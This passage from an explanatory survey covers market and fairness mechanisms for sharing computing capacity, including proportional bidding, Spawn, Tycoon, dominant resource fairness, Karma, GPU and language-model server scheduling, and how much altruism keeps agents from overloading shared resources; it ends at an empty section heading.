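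The lowest total occurs when s is one half. Suppose one agent values capacity at 1 per unit and a very large number of tiny agents value it at 1/2. Each tiny agent has almost no effect on the price, so together they bid it up to 1/2. At that price the large agent takes half the capacity and the others share the rest, so the total value is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. The large agent could get more capacity by bidding higher, but it would then pay a higher price on its whole share. It pays 1/4 for capacity worth 1/2 to it, a gain of 1/4. If it ignored its effect on the price, it would bid the price up to 1 and get all the capacity, but gain nothing. With ten small agents, the total would be about 0.76.

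The loss here comes from market power, so it is small when no agent takes a large share. For example, if the agent with the highest marginal value receives a tenth of the capacity, the total value is at least 91 per cent of the maximum. This bound holds for any value functions that are never negative, rise with the share and have slopes that never increase, whereas the bounds for selfish routing worsen as delay functions become steeper. It also extends to agents that need several resources at once and bid for each separately. But it applies to the total value of the capacity, including the part that agents pay to the operator. In the limiting case, the agents together pay 1/2 and keep only 1/4.

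The mechanism also requires competition for each resource. A single bidder gets all of a resource for any positive bid, so it always gains by bidding less, and no equilibrium exists. Johari and Tsitsiklis found the same problem when every agent needs two links and one link has more capacity than the other. The larger link always has more capacity than the agents can use, so at least one agent pays for capacity it cannot use and can lower its bid. They solve this by letting agents request capacity for free on a link where nobody else is paying.

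### Markets for idle computers

The idea of running computers as a market is older than these results. In 1988 papers excerpted in Infominer's *The Agoric Papers*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy processor time, storage and one another's services. An idle machine would cost almost nothing to use, so even trivial work would be worth running on it. Competing uses would raise the price until it reflected the value of the least valuable job still running. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes processor scheduling as an auction and storage management as a series of market negotiations.

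Some of the researchers who studied computational ecosystems built a market of this kind at Xerox. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a system that sold unused time on a network of office workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next block of time, usually a minute long. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, which gave tasks a reason to bid what the time was worth to them. A task with no competitors paid nothing. Large computations received a steady income and divided it among their subtasks, which bid for their own machine time.

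The market itself used about 10 per cent of the machines' computing power and divided machine time roughly in proportion to funding. In a simulation with 64 machines, three applications funded in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 received time in the ratio 2.95 : 1.77 : 1. The match was worse in another simulation, where funding in the ratio 10 : 5 : 1 gave time in the ratio 12.1 : 4.7 : 1. Prices also responded to demand. On six real machines, a new task doubled the total funding, and the average price doubled soon after the task's first successful bid.

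However, individual auctions were volatile. Waldspurger and colleagues examined one repeated auction in which three tasks received 3, 2 and 1 dollars per round. Tasks that lost kept their money and bid more in the next round. The price averaged 6 dollars, the tasks' total income per round, but swung between 3 and 8. They concluded that it would be simpler to divide the machine directly in proportion to the tasks' incomes. The price would then stay at 6 dollars, and the shares would be exactly 3 : 2 : 1. Proportional sharing therefore removes this source of volatility, though prices still change when demand changes.

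### Bidding with a fixed budget

*Tycoon*, a 2004 paper by Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues at HP Labs, describes a market that uses proportional sharing. They ran it on 22 computers in California and England. A user gives each computer a sum of credits and a period over which to spend it. The computer divides the credits by the period to get the user's bid, then allocates processor time in proportion to the bids. It recalculates the shares every 10 seconds and charges less to users who do not take their full share.

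Bids in Tycoon stay in force until the user changes them or the money runs out, so a user can set them once and leave them. The system still rewards users who hold back. In one experiment, two users started with identical bids, but one ran jobs all the time and the other only occasionally. The occasional user had saved credits by the time it began a job, so it received 75 per cent of the processor time instead of the 50 per cent that fixed equal shares would have given it. Users in a hurry could also spend faster. When one user shortened the spending period partway through a job, the job sped up about 20 seconds later. Tycoon itself used less than 5 per cent of the computing power for most tasks.

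A user with many machines to choose from can leave the bidding to software. If others have bid yᵢ on machine i and the user gives that machine weight wᵢ, the best bid xᵢ makes xᵢ + yᵢ proportional to √(wᵢyᵢ) on every machine worth bidding on. Suppose a user with 4 credits gives two machines equal weight, and others have bid 4 on the first and 1 on the second. The best bids are 2 on each, which buy a third of the first machine and two thirds of the second. If the user had only 1 credit, it would be best to bid it all on the second machine.

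An agent in the Kelly mechanism can keep any money it does not bid. If it instead has a fixed budget of credits that are useless outside the system, it has no reason to save them and cannot exceed its budget when its need is great. Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, analysed this case for agents that have equal budgets and would each get the same value from owning all the machines. In the worst case, the total value at equilibrium is a fraction of the maximum proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of agents.

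An example with 100 agents and 10 machines shows how this happens. Ten agents are specialists. Each can use only one machine, which it values at 1, and no two specialists use the same machine. The other 90 agents value every machine at 0.1. Each agent has 1 credit. The specialists bid everything on their own machines, and the others spread their credits evenly, so each machine receives 1 credit from its specialist and 9 from the rest. Each specialist therefore gets only a tenth of its machine. The total value is 1.9, whereas giving every machine to its specialist would produce 10.

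That better allocation would leave 90 agents with nothing, so the loss comes with a good deal more equality. Feldman and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations, but with a much smaller loss. The market's total value was at least 90 per cent of the maximum, and every agent valued its own share at no less than 97 per cent of what it thought any other agent's share was worth. The allocation with the highest total value was much less fair. When all agents used the best-response method, their bids settled within five rounds.

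These results depend on the agents having equal budgets. Feldman and colleagues chose equal budgets because an agent with an extremely large budget could make the outcome very inefficient or very unfair. A market can divide resources well for given budgets, but someone still has to decide what those budgets are.

### Why organisations seldom used them

In Spawn, administrators negotiated how much funding each user received. Tycoon could work this way too, or users could bring their own machines and earn credits by letting others use them. The second method suits separate organisations that pool their computers. Within one organisation, administrators who have already decided how important each user is could turn those decisions into fixed shares of capacity. A market then adds value mainly when a user's needs vary from job to job, since fixed shares give users no reason to say which jobs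 can wait.

The designers of these markets gave other reasons why so few existed. Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that programmers had not yet had a compelling need for them. Better tools had let one person, or a few who trusted one another, manage ever larger programs, and Miller and Drexler accepted that central planning makes sense on a small scale. When Lai and colleagues described Tycoon, they knew of no market for computing resources that was operating. They blamed the effort of bidding, since earlier systems made users either bid constantly or wait a long time for resources. They thought most users would rather start a program and forget about it until it finished.

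Both explanations come from people who were promoting markets, and neither is based on a survey of organisations that had considered using one. Tycoon's standing bids and automatic bidding reduced the effort of bidding, but users still had to decide how much each job was worth. Software agents could take over more of that work, though an agent that bids badly would waste its owner's budget.

### Buying over several rounds

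Agents that need a large amount of computing power may buy it gradually, and each purchase can raise the price of the next. Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*, using a model borrowed from financial markets. In each round, the price rises with the amount agents buy and falls with the amount they sell. Part of the change is permanent, and the rest lasts only for that round.

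Suppose two agents each need 12 units of capacity within two rounds. The price starts at 1 dollar and rises permanently by 1 cent for each unit bought. Every unit bought in a round costs the price reached after all of that round's purchases. The pair would pay the least, 28.32 dollars in total, if each agent bought 6 units per round. But each would gain by buying more in the first round, before the other agent's later purchases raise the price further. In equilibrium, each buys 8 units in the first round and 4 in the second, and together they pay 28.48 dollars.

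The loss in this example is under 1 per cent, but no general limit applies if some agents buy while others sell. Hossain and colleagues prove that the best total welfare can then be any multiple of the welfare at equilibrium. Their proof uses two agents that trade in opposite directions, one of which in effect supplies the other. If all agents only buy, and each needs a fixed amount at the lowest cost, the price of anarchy is at most of order

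n²T²γ², where γ = α/(α + 2β).

Here n is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and α and β measure the permanent and temporary effects of a purchase on the price. If both effects are uncertain, γ takes its largest possible value. The bound grows quickly, so for many agents or rounds it guarantees little more than that the loss is finite. In markets for reserved computing time, allowing resale moves capacity to agents that need it more, but it also creates trade in both directions, where this bound does not apply.

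This model has a unique equilibrium, and agents can learn to reach it from prices alone if they can estimate α and β accurately. Hossain and colleagues tested their learning method on Canadian-US dollar exchange rate data, but prices for computing power may respond to demand quite differently.

### Sellers that learn to charge more

Sellers can have market power too. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, Zai and Berry (2026) simulated competing firms that serve customers from one congested resource. Customers choose the firm with the lowest total of price and congestion cost. Each firm tries different prices and learns which bring in the most revenue, without knowing how demand depends on price. The firms can charge from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

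With two firms, both 0.05 and 0.15 are equilibrium prices, and the firms settled on 0.15. When they explored less before settling, they ended at about 0.35, which is above any equilibrium price of the single-round game. The firms did not communicate, but both could see the prices from recent rounds, so each could learn that cutting its price might lead the other to do the same. Firms that remembered more rounds tended to charge more. With three firms, prices settled at 0.05, although less exploration could raise them here too. The paper presents only a few examples of one simple market, so it shows that high prices can arise but not how often they would.

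Raising the price of a congested resource can help, because the price also acts as a toll. Suppose, as Zai and Berry do, that when X customers are served, the last one would accept a combined price and congestion cost of at most 1 − X. Suppose also, for illustration, that each customer's congestion cost is X. The best price for customers and firms together would then be 1/3, the marginal-cost toll.

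| Price | Simulated outcome | Customers served | Total benefit | Benefit that customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three firms | 0.475 | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| 0.15 | Two firms | 0.425 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| 0.35 | Two firms, less exploration | 0.325 | 0.167 | 0.053 |

Under this assumption, competition among three firms makes the service too cheap and so too crowded, because each firm ignores the congestion that its customers cause for its rivals' customers. The price of 0.35 is almost ideal for total benefit, but customers keep less than half of what they would at 0.05. A regulator that forced the price down would help customers but increase congestion. A public operator could instead charge 1/3 and return the revenue to customers.

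## Can sharing rules without money do the same?

Many organisations share computers without charging for them. Their schedulers divide capacity according to what users report or what the machines can measure, and users learn to influence both. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for instance 80 per cent of the time. Some users added useless loops to their programs to make their machines look busy. The same researchers report in USENIX's *Proceedings of NSDI ’11* (2011) that a scheduler at Yahoo had separate slots for the map and reduce stages of a data-processing job. A user who noticed that map slots were scarce submitted all his jobs as long reduce stages that also did the map work.

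These stories are anecdotes from operators. Asking users to behave well does not seem to work either. *Themis* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) quotes the operator of a large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. The operator had told users to "play nice" but found that "there were always individuals who would ignore the rules and dominate the capacity".

A scheduler that tries to keep its machines full also rewards lying. Suppose two users share 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and every task needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Memory runs out at 50 tasks, which leaves half the processors idle. If one user falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, giving all the memory to that user appears to fill the whole cluster, so the scheduler favours that user.

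### Fair shares of several resources

The usual rule for a single resource is max-min fairness. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the second smallest and so on, without giving any user more than it asks for. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20 per cent, it gets that much and the others get 40 per cent each. The first user would gain nothing by asking for more, because it could not use the extra time. The other two would still get 40 per cent each if they asked for more. The rule is therefore strategyproof, at least when users care only about the current round.

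Real jobs need several resources at once. In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Ghodsi and co-authors proposed dominant resource fairness, which applies max-min fairness to users' dominant shares. A user's dominant share is the largest share they hold of any one resource.

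One of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, their dominant shares are equal when

2x/9 = y/3.

The cluster's limits are x + 3y ≤ 9 for processors and 4x + y ≤ 18 for memory. The largest allocation with equal dominant shares is x = 3 and y = 2, which gives each user a dominant share of two thirds. A scheduler can reach it by always launching the next task for the user with the lower dominant share.

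| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors in use | Memory in use (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3/9 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 |

Both users run more tasks than they would with half the cluster each, which would let A run 2.25 tasks and B run 1.5. Neither envies the other's allocation; with B's 6 processors and 2 GB, for example, A could run only half a task. More generally, when dominant shares are equal, nobody else holds a larger share of a user's dominant resource than that user does, so swapping allocations with another user would never let it run more tasks.

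Lying does not help an agent either. If A claims to need 2 processors per task, its allocation is enough for only 2.25 tasks because it includes processors A cannot use. If A claims to need only 2 GB per task, its allocation is again enough for only 2.25 tasks because it includes too little memory.

The general argument is short if all users have unlimited work and need some of every resource. Suppose a lie let one user run more tasks. That user would hold a larger share of its dominant resource. The rule would raise everyone else's dominant share to at least the same level, so every user would hold more of every resource. But at least one resource was already fully used when everyone was honest, so this is impossible.

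### What equal shares give up

The allocation in the example leaves 4 GB of memory idle. A market would use everything. If each user started with half of each resource and traded at market prices, A would run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, a total of 5.7 instead of 5. The users therefore run about 13 per cent fewer tasks under the fair allocation than they would in a market.

But an agent can manipulate the market by misreporting its needs. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, the price of memory rises and the price of processors falls. B, which depends on processors, can then run 1.8 tasks instead of 1.6, while A, which depends on memory, drops from 4.1 to 3.6.

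Dominant resource fairness can also make a user worse off when the operator adds capacity. Suppose a cluster has 12 processors and 12 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 2 processors and 1 GB, and each of user B's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Each user runs 4 tasks. If the operator quadruples the memory, B's dominant resource becomes processors, and the rule now gives A 3 tasks and B 6. The USENIX paper proves that no rule can avoid this problem if it wastes nothing and always gives users at least what they could get from an equal share of the cluster.

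Some schedulers used in practice divided each machine into identical slots, whatever the tasks needed. Ghodsi and co-authors compared this approach with dominant resource fairness by simulating both on a week of jobs from Facebook. The rule cut the completion times of larger jobs by up to 66 per cent but did not help the smallest.

The basic rule also treats the cluster as one machine. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) splits the same 9 processors and 18 GB between a server with 1 processor and 14 GB and another with 8 processors and 4 GB. User A can then fit only one task on each server, so the allocation of 3 tasks to A and 2 to B is impossible. The paper's extension of the rule accounts for what each server can hold and remains strategyproof, but it guarantees the benefit of sharing only in a weaker sense.

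### Demands that change over time

Users' needs often vary a great deal. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) examined records from Google and the database company Snowflake and found that, for 40 to 70 per cent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

A scheduler could apply max-min fairness separately in each round. Agents would still gain nothing by lying, but their total allocations could become very unequal. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three agents each contribute one unit per round to a common pool. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants 6. All three have the same total demand, but the first two receive 4 units each and the third receives 1, because it gets nothing in return for the unit it lends the others in each of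 the first two rounds.

A scheduler could prevent this by equalising users' running totals, but users can then gain by lying. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) illustrates this with an example from Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, with 8 units available in each round.

| Round | Users who each want 8 units | Allocations if user 1 is honest | Allocations if user 1 asks for nothing in round 1 |
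|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 8 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 4 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 6 and 2 |

The lie raises user 1's total from 9 units to 10. Because user 1 has nothing after the first round, it gets as much as user 3 in the second. In the third round it is behind user 2, so the scheduler lets it catch up. The lie also reduces user 3's total from 6 units to 4.

Fikioris and colleagues prove that such lies can never raise a user's total by more than half when there is one resource. They compare each user's total so far with what it would have been if everyone had been honest. When the liar gives up some units, the combined gains of the users who are ahead can grow by at most that amount, and they cannot grow in rounds when the liar tells the truth. These gains therefore never exceed the liar's honest total. Since some other user gains at least as much whenever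 the liar comes out ahead, as user 2 does in the example, the liar's own gain is at most half its honest total.

In the worst case found, a user gains close to 41 per cent. Asking for too much never helps. With several resources, the bound rises to a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ depends on how much the relative importance of the resources differs between users. ρ can be much larger than one half, but a user still needs to know other users' future demands to be sure of gaining.

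### Credits for lending

Karma uses credits to keep track of past sharing. Every user has a fair share of the resource, and the operator guarantees a fraction of it. The rest of each share goes into a common pool, and in return every user receives some free credits each round. A user that needs less than its guaranteed amount lends what is left and earns a credit for each unit that somebody borrows. A borrower gives up one credit for each unit, whether it comes from a lender or the pool. If users want to borrow more units than are available, the borrower with the most credits comes first. If more units are available than users want to borrow, the lender with the fewest credits lends first, and so earns credits first.

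Vuppalapati and colleagues give an example in which three users with the same average demand share 6 units per round for five rounds. With max-min fairness in each round, one user receives 10 units in total and another only 5. With Karma, all three receive 8. In the fourth round, the users want more than is available. User C has 11 credits and the others have 7 and 6, so C gets 4 units and the others get only their guaranteed 1 each.

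On workloads from real systems, Karma reduced the disparity in performance between users by a factor of up to about 2.4 without changing average performance. Here too, under-reporting demand can increase a user's total by at most half, but if the user guesses wrongly about others' future demands, its total can fall by a factor of (n + 2)/2, where n is the number of users. That factor is 3 for four users and 51 for a hundred. However, the proofs cover only the version of Karma with no guaranteed share.

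Zahedi and Freeman argue that Karma still does not protect lenders well enough. They propose a stricter standard, credit fairness, under which agents that have lent resources get priority in recovering them. In their example, the third agent would get all 3 units in the last round, so each agent's total would be 3. But they prove that no rule can be credit fair, strategyproof and free of waste if it ignores the agents' identities. Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives up full strategyproofness. An agent cannot gain in the current round by lying, but might gain later.

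Credits also avoid one problem with tolls, because rich users cannot buy more credits. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested a different credit scheme with people recruited online. In each round, randomly paired participants bid credits for a resource according to how urgently they needed it, and credits passed from those who used it to those who gave way. Almost everyone did better than under random allocation, even though their bids were not the best in theory.

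### Jobs that need many processors at once

GPU jobs pose further problems because a job that trains an AI model often needs several GPUs at once and holds them for hours. In the records that Mahajan and colleagues studied, the median task lasted 3.75 hours. If a scheduler reassigns GPUs only when tasks finish, a new job may wait a very long time for its fair share.

Which GPUs a job gets also matters. Suppose two jobs each need four GPUs and the cluster has two machines with four GPUs each. Giving each job two GPUs on each machine satisfies dominant resource fairness. But the parts of a training job exchange data constantly, and some jobs run much more slowly when this data has to cross a network. Two such jobs would both run faster if each had its own machine.

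Themis therefore compares finishing times. Each user's application may include many related training jobs. Themis divides the application's expected running time in the shared cluster by the time it would take alone on an equal part of the cluster. A ratio above 1 means that sharing slows the application. Themis leases GPUs to applications, and when leases expire, it offers the free GPUs to the applications with the highest ratios. Each of these applications reports what its ratio would be with various sets of GPUs, and a central program chooses the allocation that minimises the product of the ratios.

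An application could try to gain by exaggerating its need, so Themis withholds part of what each one wins, which acts as a penalty in computing time. The more an application's presence worsens the others' ratios, the less it keeps. If its presence doubles the product of the others' ratios, it keeps half of its award. The withheld GPUs go to applications outside the auction so that they do not stand idle. In tests on recorded workloads, Themis was at least 2.25 times as fair as existing schedulers by its own measure and used the cluster 5 to 250 per cent more efficiently.

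Some training jobs also change speed as they progress, so an allocation that looks fair now may be unfair later. *Shockwave* (2022) forecasts these changes and uses the forecasts in a simulated market for GPU time. It can handle 900 jobs on 256 GPUs and make a new schedule every 120 seconds. According to Georgiou (*The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference*, 2026), Shockwave improved fairness by a factor of 2 and the time to finish a whole set of jobs by a factor of 1.3. Georgiou also points out that such methods are too slow to choose where each request runs inside a language-model cluster, where a decision must take less than a millisecond.

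### The order of service

A simpler kind of rule decides only which waiting job a machine serves next. In 1995 the computer scientist Scott Shenker showed how much the choice of such a rule can affect selfish behaviour. He compared first-come-first-served with a rule he called Fair Share, in a model where agents choose how much traffic to send to one server.

Suppose ten agents share a server that can finish an average of 100 jobs a second, with random arrivals and service times. Each job is worth 4 points to its agent, and every 10 milliseconds of delay costs 1 point. The agents' total gain is highest when they send 50 jobs a second in total. The average delay is then 20 milliseconds, and the total gain is 100 points a second. Under first-come-first-served, an agent that sends more slows everyone's jobs equally. In equilibrium the agents send 69 jobs a second, the average delay is 33 milliseconds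 and the total gain is 51 points a second.

Fair Share gives top priority to an equal amount of traffic from every agent, set by the agent that sends the least. It divides the remaining traffic in the same way into layers of lower and lower priority, and the server interrupts a job whenever one of higher priority arrives. If all ten agents each send 5 jobs a second and one then doubles its rate, the average number of jobs in the system rises from 1 to 1.22. Under first-come-first-served, the other nine agents bear 45 per cent of the extra waiting. Under Fair Share, the agent that sent more bears all of it. That agent therefore has no reason to send more than 5 jobs a second, and the group reaches the best outcome without a toll.

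This works because the agents are identical. Shenker proved that no order of service can guarantee an efficient equilibrium when agents differ in how they value speed and volume. But Fair Share still guarantees three things that first-come-first-served does not: there is only one equilibrium, agents can find it easily, and no agent in it envies another.

### Policies fixed in advance

George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Akash Nanavati generalised this approach in 2004 with coordination mechanisms, in which the designer gives each machine a fixed local policy before knowing which jobs will arrive. Each job's owner then selfishly chooses a machine. The designer tries to pick policies that make the price of anarchy of the resulting game as low as possible.

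In the earlier example of jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 on two servers, one equilibrium had both large jobs on the same server. This is no longer an equilibrium if each server runs its longest job first, instead of delaying every job by the total load. The second large job finishes at time 4, but on the other server it would run before the small jobs and finish at time 2, so it moves. The last small job on that server now finishes at time 4, so it moves to the first server, where it finishes at time 3. Both servers then have a load of 3, which is the optimum.

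Under this policy, a job never has to wait for a shorter one, so the longest job can settle first, then the second longest and so on, as if a central scheduler were placing them in that order. With m identical servers, the price of anarchy for the busiest server falls from 2 − 2/(m + 1) to 4/3 − 1/(3m). For ten servers, it falls from 1.82 to 1.30. Two servers with jobs of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 show the worst case. The jobs finish at time 7 when each chooses its own server, but a planner could finish them by time 6.

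However, running the longest job first gives agents a reason to pad their jobs. Running the shortest first removes that incentive, and a server can stop agents from understating a job's length by cutting the job off at its declared length. But running the shortest first has a price of anarchy of 2 − 1/m for m servers, or 1.9 for ten, which is a worse guarantee than running the longest first provides.

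A policy can also rely on a threat. In the example of a thousand jobs, suppose server B works normally with up to 500 jobs but holds every job for 1.001 seconds if there are more. Each job on B would be better off on server A if B had 501 jobs, but no job on A gains by moving when B has 500. The even split, which is optimal, is therefore the only stable division. Nobody pays anything, and B never imposes the delay once the jobs have settled.

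The operator of B must know how fast A is, and the threat becomes harmful if many jobs move at once. A good threshold is also harder to choose when both servers slow down under load and the amount of traffic is unknown. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that in this setting, for two parallel links whose delays rise in a straight line with traffic, adding delays can lower the worst ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19, but no further.

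### Clients of a language-model server

Servers that run language models need a fair way to choose among requests whose length in tokens (words or pieces of words) they do not know in advance. If a server takes one request from each client in turn, clients can gain by putting more work into each request. If it limits each client's requests per minute, capacity may go unused when only a few clients are active.

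In 2024 Ying Sheng and co-authors proposed the virtual token counter. The server keeps a counter for each client and raises it for every token read or written for that client. Output tokens usually count for more because they take more work. When the server has room for another request, it takes one from the waiting client with the lowest counter. If two clients always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays below a fixed limit, however long the server runs.

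When a client returns after a break, the server raises its counter to match the lowest among active clients, so that it cannot shut out everyone else while it catches up. This is the opposite of Karma's approach. Raising the counter keeps service steady for active clients, but a client that needs the server only occasionally gets no reward for having left it free.

Later schedulers try to make this fairness less wasteful. A server can save work by reusing its results for requests that begin with the same text, but serving clients strictly by their counters can separate such requests. Shiyi Cao and co-authors (2025) let requests with reusable text go first as long as their client has not used up an allowance. The server can then handle more requests, but the temporary differences in service between clients are somewhat larger.

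Clients gain little by misstating the length of their requests under the token counter, because it counts tokens as the server produces them, not from a declared length. Splitting a long answer into several requests can backfire, since each new request usually has to include the earlier text, which adds to the count. Clients have more reason to split their work if the server gives priority to requests it expects to be short, because short pieces could get ahead of other clients' requests, although counting the tokens actually used would limit the advantage.

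Splitting accounts is a more serious problem. If ten clients always have requests waiting, each gets a tenth of the service. A client that opens two more accounts gets three shares out of twelve, or a quarter, while each of the others drops to about 8 per cent. Max-min fairness, dominant resource fairness and Karma have the same weakness because they give every account a share. Proportional sharing by bids avoids this, since a client that divides its bid among three accounts gets the same total as before. Nagle left account splitting out of his analysis, but an operator that does not charge for use has to make extra accounts hard to get or assign shares to whole organisations.

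## Does it help if agents weigh the group's interest or give up the choice?

Prices and sharing rules change how agents act but leave them selfish. A company that writes its own agents can also program them to weigh the group's interest, or let something else choose for them.

### How much weight is enough?

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, calculated how much agents would have to care about the group to stop overloading a shared resource. Each of n agents chooses a demand xᵢ. If the total demand X exceeds the capacity C, every excess unit causes a loss of β, which the agents share equally. Agent i's payoff is

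Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n)·max(0, X − C).

The severity β lies between 1 and n, so an agent that adds a unit beyond capacity still gains, even though the group as a whole loses.

Suppose five agents share a capacity of 20, each can demand at most 10, and β is 1.6. Selfish agents all demand 10, so the load is 50, which exceeds capacity by 30. Each agent bears 1.6/5 × 30 = 9.6 of the penalty and has a payoff of 0.4. If each demanded 4, the load would equal capacity and each would have a payoff of 4.

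Now let each agent put a weight w on the group's average payoff and 1 − w on its own. Under overload, one more unit of demand changes the agent's own payoff by 1 − β/n and the group's average by (1 − β)/n. The agent stops adding demand when

(1 − w)(1 − β/n) + w(1 − β)/n ≤ 0.

Multiplying by n turns the left side into (n − β) − w(n − 1), so the condition is

w ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1).

For five agents and β = 1.6, the threshold is 3.4/4 = 0.85. Below capacity, an agent that demands more raises both its own payoff and the group's, so agents above the threshold fill the resource and then stop. The formula determines only the total, so any division of the 20 units, however unequal, is an equilibrium.

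With 100 agents and the same β, the threshold is 98.4/99, or about 0.994. A weight that works for a small team can therefore be too low for a larger one. A weight of 0.9 is enough for at most 7 agents, and 0.99 for at most 61.

Much of this effect comes from using an average, which shrinks each agent's share as n grows, so agents in a large population need not be almost selfless. At the threshold, an agent counts another agent's loss as 53 per cent of an equal loss of its own when n is 5, and 62 per cent when n is 100. The figure never exceeds 1/β, or 62.5 per cent, however many agents there are. A designer who expects the population to grow could fix this percentage instead of w.

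### What the simulation tests

Mumcu and Yilmaz simulated five agents sharing a capacity of 20 for 20 steps, using five small language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They raised the weight on the group's interest from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With β at 1.6, overload was frequent at low weights and fell most sharply near 0.85, although it fell earlier and more gradually for some models. They also tested one model, Phi-3.5-mini, with β at 3, which gives a predicted threshold of 0.5. Overload persisted below that threshold and disappeared once the weight reached it.

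However, the language models made few of the decisions. They proposed possible demands, and a formula gave each one a private score and a group score. The private score was the demand divided by the largest demand allowed. The group score was the predicted total welfare, calculated from the true capacity and the true β, with a running average of past demand used to estimate what the other agents would do. The program then chose the proposal with the highest weighted score, so the group's welfare counted in the choice whatever the model proposed.

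The simulation therefore shows that the rule still works when agents must estimate one another's demand and choose from a short list. It provides almost no evidence about whether a language model would weigh the group's interest if asked to.

It is also an imperfect test of the threshold. If the group score is predicted welfare divided by capacity, as Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest, more demand stops raising the combined score under overload when

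w ≥ C/(C + M(β − 1)),

where M is the largest demand allowed. With M at 10, this gives 0.5 when β is 3, as the theorem does, but 0.77 instead of 0.85 when β is 1.6. No single value of M matches the theorem in both cases. The number of agents does not appear in this condition at all, so the simulation cannot support the prediction for large populations.

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) left the decision to language models, which they prompted to maximise either their own payoff or the group's total. In a simulation of fishing from a shared pond, moving from the least to the most group-minded of six settings made the stock last about four months longer on average. It also raised the total catch by about 120 units, compared with about 30 for a written agreement that nobody enforced. Without such prompts, four of the five models showed little or no concern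 for others.

Agents told to help the group did so, at least where the helpful action was obvious. In the fishing case, taking fewer fish helps the others whatever they do. The most helpful choice is less obvious when agents choose among servers, because it depends on which servers the others have chosen.

### When altruism makes the worst case worse

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, studied congestion games whose agents count each second of another agent's delay as α seconds of their own. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1 cares only about total delay. They restate a result that Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors published in 2010. For atomic games with straight-line delays, the price of anarchy is

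(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for complete altruists.

Caring about the group can keep agents stuck in a slow arrangement, as a variant of the earlier game shows. Three agents each have their own server and link, and each can instead use the other two agents' servers and the next agent's link. Suppose a server now delays each of its users by 2 seconds for every agent using it, while a link still adds 1 second for every agent using it. If all three agents use their own resources, each takes 3 seconds, for a total of 9. If all three choose the alternative, each spends 4 seconds at each of two servers and 1 second on a link, or 9 seconds, for a total of 27.

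Suppose the agents are in this worse state and one considers going back. It would be the third user of its server and the second user of its link, so it would take 6 + 2 = 8 seconds, 1 second less than now. A selfish agent would move, and the others would soon follow it to the best outcome. But the move would also delay the other two agents by a total of 1 second. An agent that cares only about the total time would see no gain from moving, so it could stay. If the links were slightly slower, moving would increase the total time, and that agent would have a reason to stay.

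All three would benefit if they moved together, but each agent, however altruistic, controls only its own choice. An altruist also rejects some moves that a selfish agent would make, so more states can be stable. Some of these new stable states are good, and once α reaches 1, the best possible outcome is always an equilibrium.

| α | Worst equilibrium, several resources per agent | Upper limit for the best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium, one server per agent |
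|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each figure is a total delay divided by the lowest possible total delay. The last column covers the case where every agent can use every server and chooses one without randomising. Altruism helps there even in the worst case, but it does not help if agents randomise. When m altruists each pick one of m identical servers at random, none can lower the expected total delay by choosing differently, yet that total is almost twice the minimum when m is large.

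These results are consistent with those of Mumcu and Yilmaz. In their model, welfare depends only on total demand, so any agent that cuts back under overload brings the group closer to the best outcome, even if it acts alone. Traps are also absent when agents are very small and all completely altruistic. Each then acts as if it paid the marginal-cost toll, and the outcome is optimal in any network.

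### When only some agents are altruistic

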